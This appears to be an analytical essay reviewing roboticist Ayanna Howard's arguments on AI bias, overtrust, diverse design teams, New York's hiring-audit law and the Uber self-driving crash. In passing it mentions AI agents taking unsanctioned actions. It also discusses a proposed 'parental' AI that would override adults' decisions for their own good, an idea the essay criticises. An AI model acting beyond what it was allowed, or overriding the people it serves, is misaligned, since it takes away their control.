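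Refusal makes sense only where people have a safe alternative. An inattentive driver can go back to steering, although a tired one may not be any safer doing so. A robot can't reasonably refuse to guide someone out of a fire because that person trusted it too much last time. Penn State's *CAREER* project page describes Wagner's plans for robots that prevent overtrust in emergencies, where there may be no time to explain. Designers also have to avoid scaring people away from machines that work. Ullrich and colleagues mention paper mill operators in 1988 who distrusted automated controllers and so missed their benefits.

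### Persuasion and the good parent

Howard worries more that AI will persuade people to do harm than that it will attack them. On Embedded, she gave the milder example of a company that learns someone goes shopping when angry. It could fill that person's feed with infuriating posts and profit from the spending spree. She also recalled a leaked report that an advertising company had sold profiles of teenage girls, with depression as one of the emotional triggers. She admitted that some of what she knew about such practices was rumour. She thought most targeting still relied on the data people leave behind, but that companies were experimenting with more deliberate manipulation.

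In these cases people use AI to influence other people for money, which is very different from a machine talking someone into violence. There is some evidence that people will do questionable things when a robot asks. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which participants were likely to follow a robot's odd and potentially destructive instructions under certain conditions. The students who opened the dormitory door despite thinking of a bomb are a more worrying example. In both cases, though, the request was small and researchers had arranged it. AI can also do harm without persuading anyone, and human compliance does not explain the danger from AI agents' unsanctioned actions in 2026.

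As a safeguard, Howard has proposed that AI should treat people as a good parent treats a child. This is quite different from the best-known rules for robots, the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first. A good parent also protects a child from harm, but doesn't take orders from the child and tries to prepare the child to manage alone eventually. A parental AI might therefore make people do some of their own checking, even when they would rather leave it all to the machine.

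But somebody has to decide what is best for the person, and a company that profits from keeping customers dependent would make a bad parent. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Howard's first remedy, a robot that states its uncertainty and leaves the decision to the user, as she told Science Friday she wanted. If a car won't drive itself for the owner's own good, it takes that decision away, and most adults would object to a machine treating them like a child, even if it were right.

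## Who builds the technology, and what the book asks people to do

Howard traces both problems to the people who design the machines. "Bias in AI is the responsibility of the designer," she told Demaitre, adding that most designers are much alike and largely male. She thinks people design from their own experience. She told Audible that she can't expect someone who isn't a Black woman to know what that life is like, so the field needs more people like her. In her view, a Black woman and a white man would build something better together than either would alone.

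Her spacesuit story illustrates this, though imperfectly. NASA's suits excluded Howard, who is five feet tall, but she told Lost in the Stacks that they also excluded people over six feet, most of whom are men. NASA already employed Howard as an engineer, and that didn't change the suits. To make a difference, she would have had to be on the team that chose the sizes, and her colleagues would have had to listen.

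Howard thinks colleagues start to listen when about 30% of the room shares an experience. If only one person raises a problem, she told Audible, the others decide it is "a you issue". Once several people raise it, the rest begin to make the point themselves, even when nobody who shares the experience is there. She cited no study for the figure, which seems to come from her own experience.

This target is hard for a small team to meet. The World Economic Forum estimated that women held about 30% of AI jobs worldwide in 2022. If companies drew teams of five at random from that workforce, 17% of teams would have no women and another 36% would have only one. Black and Latino engineers are much scarcer. They made up about 5% of the engineers whom Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) recruited for an experiment in *Biased Programmers?*, a group slightly more diverse than American software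 engineers in general. At 5%, about 98% of teams would have at most one Black or Latino member.

Howard conceded to Science Friday that although she is Black and female, she was trained as a roboticist and still thinks like one. If training makes engineers think alike, hiring more women with the same degrees may change less than she hopes.

### What a mixed team changes

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether biased programs come from biased programmers or from biased data. They asked about 400 engineers, most of them students or recent graduates on a machine learning course, to each write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from the kind of details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew.

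Some engineers received training data that was unrepresentative in a realistic way, and others received representative data. Two more groups received the unrepresentative data, one with a reminder that algorithms can be biased and the other with that reminder plus a short, plain guide to correcting the data. The researchers also ran the programs on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

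Most of the bias came from the flawed data. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. This counts against the simplest version of Howard's claim, in which programmers write their own prejudices into the code.

But programs by people from the same demographic group did tend to make similar errors. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong in the same way than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled out more of the error. When two programs are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging leaves (1 + *r*)/2 of the error variance, a standard measure of how large the errors are. That is 90% for a correlation of 0.8 and 60% for a correlation of 0.2.

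This supports Howard's view that people with different lives build better technology together. But a more accurate program isn't always fairer. If both programs score women five points too low, the average of their scores will also be five points too low.

The experiment also left out the stages where a mixed team might matter most. The researchers had already chosen the data and the outcome to predict, and the engineers worked alone, so they had no chance to object to one another's choices. The experiment could show little about race because the four groups included only about 20 Black and Latino engineers in total.

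The evidence for those earlier stages comes from interviews. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One participant recalled that accessibility had been a side issue until a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. Others said that mixed teams had noticed defaults based on men's experience.

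These stories match what Howard expects, but they are the recollections of staff who were asked about diversity. The researchers didn't measure bias in the finished systems or compare these teams with uniform ones. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists uniform teams among six warning signs of bias, but it appears to draw on the same company and projects, so it adds little independent support.

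### What Howard asks of companies

Some of Howard's remedies come from the book and others from interviews. Listeners report that the book calls for more diverse designers and asks everyone to examine their own biases, and one reviewer on Howard's Goodreads page says it includes her advice about male voices. Her proposals for mixing professions and for outside audits come from interviews. She told Embedded that she wrote the book so that people would push back on technology, but her details about consumer pressure come from that interview.

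Howard wants companies to make AI the way studios make films, with everyone involved from the start. Social scientists, ethicists and specialists in how people use machines would work alongside the programmers, and the team would release nothing until all of them were represented. On Science Friday, she added that engineers should work with a community to identify its problem before they offer a solution. This approach fits her concession about training better than hiring more engineers does, and the story of the deaf colleague suggests why it could work.

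But an ethicist on the team may have no power to stop a product. Lost in the Stacks raised the case of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI bias who left Google in December 2020. The show said she was forced to resign and that some critics blamed her findings on bias. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Howard has also tried to change how engineers are trained. In her course at Georgia Tech, students looked for gender stereotypes in word embeddings, tried to remove them, and then audited a data set of their own. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that this practice matters. Engineers who understood the written guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only a reminder. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias.

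In the United States, a company that turned Howard's 30% into a hiring target would now be taking a legal risk. Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million after a federal investigation into race- and sex-based hiring targets, according to Human Resources Director's *Deloitte pays $21.5m to settle US DEI discrimination probe* (2026). Accenture paid $25 million to settle similar federal allegations, according to Law360's *Accenture Pays $25M To End DOJ's Suit Over DEI Practices*. Howard didn't propose a quota, and mixing professions avoids the problem because a company can choose to hire a sociologist based on their profession.

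### Bias audits in New York

On Embedded, Howard compared AI audits to financial audits, in which a company hires an outside firm to check its accounts, and to drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA requires careful records from the start of a drug's development and demands more of products that could do more harm. Howard would also match the checks on AI to the potential harm, so a music app could go unchecked unless its data fed into surveillance. She calls both the auditor and the FDA third parties, but the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while a hired auditor can only write a report.

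Christopher White worried that whoever set the standard for fairness would have enormous power. Howard replied that the standard should cover how to carry out an audit and leave the definition of fairness open. But an auditor has to choose what to measure, and that choice largely defines fairness.

New York City chose something closer to the financial model. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish a summary and tell candidates they are using it.

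The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers, so selecting applicants by lottery would score close to 1.

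According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave the auditor to decide whether an audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision, and what evidence to collect. So New York has required audits without the standard process that Howard thought they needed.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule people. An employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its software and post nothing, and applicants can't tell that employer from one that uses no such software. Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association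 for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless". By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public audit reports.

The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could exceed half a million dollars in a year, but the city was bad at finding violations. DLA Piper describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem; when the state's auditors looked at the same 32, they found at least 17 potential problems.

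The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy focused on enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Lawyers are evidently taking the department more seriously, but fines under the hiring law would be better evidence of change than a larger budget.

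California regulators are also looking harder at hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that states and cities are acting on their own because there is no comprehensive national law. The United States still has no agency like the FDA to regulate biased AI.

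### Consumers and individuals

Howard's model for consumer pressure is the campaign against carbon emissions. She argued on Embedded that companies spent heavily on cutting emissions because enough customers threatened to go elsewhere, even though the cuts didn't increase sales. People could likewise abandon a biased search engine for a start-up's.

This works best when the person harmed is the one paying. Job applicants don't choose the employer's software, and people can't switch to another police force. In Howard's own example, cameras were fixed only after chocolate and furniture companies complained. She also admitted that people can no longer realistically withhold their data, because they could lose access to better loans or health care. She wants companies to disclose how they use the data and let people refuse some uses.

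Howard mainly asks individuals to ask questions, such as why a system works the way it does and whether they can influence it. This is good advice for someone looking at search results, who can try another search. But a rejected applicant may not know that software was used, and can't see how it treated everyone else. To question the decision, applicants need notices and audits that only companies or governments can provide.

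She also told Demaitre that people should "rewire" themselves through small daily actions, such as switching Siri to a male voice. This is easy, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes how people treat women. Howard advises the only woman on a team to write down three things she wants to say and interrupt to say them. This may help her get through the meeting, but Howard herself says colleagues are likely to dismiss a lone voice.

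### Who answers for the Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. In 2020, they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide.

Howard pointed out this contrast to Demaitre. An engineer had been charged over Volkswagen's emissions scandal, and she wondered whether a programmer who neglected a failsafe might be next. "It will be us," she warned her fellow roboticists. But Volkswagen had deliberately built software to cheat emissions tests, and deliberate cheating is much easier to prosecute than an oversight. No Uber programmer was charged. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family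 soon after the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. But it found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

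Vasquez was the only person convicted, though she had the least say in how the system worked. Howard's own account of overtrust makes it hard to leave all the blame with her. If people reliably stop checking a machine that usually works, a company that depends on one person staying alert should expect that person to fail.

### The structural critics

Structural critics would not be surprised by that outcome, since they think the main problem lies in institutions and ownership. Ruha Benjamin makes the fullest version of their case in her 2019 book *Race After Technology*, which predates Howard's. Kendra Calhoun summarises it in a review of the same name for the African American Intellectual History Society (AAIHS).

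Benjamin agrees with Howard that programmers, most of them white men, overlook how their identities shape their work. But she objects to treating discrimination as a "glitch" in an otherwise sound system. She uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation, for technologies that reproduce existing inequality while appearing more objective than past discrimination. For example, if a program sends more police to a Black neighbourhood, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests then become data that seem to prove the program right.

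On this view, Howard's remedies could succeed and still make things worse. Suppose a diverse team builds a face recogniser that is equally accurate for everyone, and the police use it mainly to watch Black people. Its accuracy would make it better at surveillance. Benjamin contrasts an app that raises money for Black people's bail with a company that profits from ankle monitors. An ankle monitor can work equally well on everybody, and a more diverse design team wouldn't change its purpose.

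Howard does care how people use these systems. On Embedded, she said that surveillance and predictive policing needed rules immediately, and compared the situation to selling nuclear weapons before anyone had written the manual. But someone who writes a manual expects the technology to stay in use, while Benjamin's argument raises the question of whether anyone should have it. City bans on facial recognition come closer to Benjamin's position, but Howard mentioned them to Demaitre mainly to warn companies to fix their problems before regulators stepped in.

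The Goodreads reviewer who accuses Howard of blaming the public compares her advice about Siri to telling people who fear climate change to turn off the lights. He thinks such advice lets people feel they are doing something while companies carry on as before. He also suspects that Amazon, which owns Audible, welcomed a book that didn't recommend unions, though he gives no evidence that the company influenced the text. Howard supports audits and regulation in her interviews, so her views are broader than he suggests, but he may still be right about the book.

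Her advice on job loss fares worst. One listener summed it up as "suck it up and work harder". Another objected to the advice to leave a dead-end job and find something you are passionate about, which is hard advice for someone a robot has just replaced. Fernández Sepúlveda, in *Official Review*, gave the book full marks but found its argument about job loss "flimsy". By her account, Howard thinks people needn't worry because humans are good at making themselves indispensable. Even if that is true of humans in general, it may not help a 55-year-old driver, because the new jobs can go to other people. A union could bargain over who bears that loss, which a worker can't easily do alone.

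Howard argues that powerful people have a reason to change because bias will eventually reach them too. A line from the book quoted on Goodreads reads, "No matter how privileged you imagine you are ..." Fernández Sepúlveda still wondered how biased AI hurts the white, male elite who create it. On Embedded, Howard mentioned college admissions, recruitment software and the possibility that AI could be used to justify a later retirement age. These could affect many comfortable people, but the richest can usually avoid them.

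Howard has a better argument, which doesn't depend on everyone being a victim. Elecia White compared fixing bias to the sloped kerbs that cities built for wheelchair users and that everyone now finds useful. Howard agreed, and added that voice recognition also began as an accessibility aid. Many repairs to biased AI could help everyone, including the people who pay for them. A ban on facial recognition or a stronger union would cost some of those people money, so they would need a different reason to accept it.
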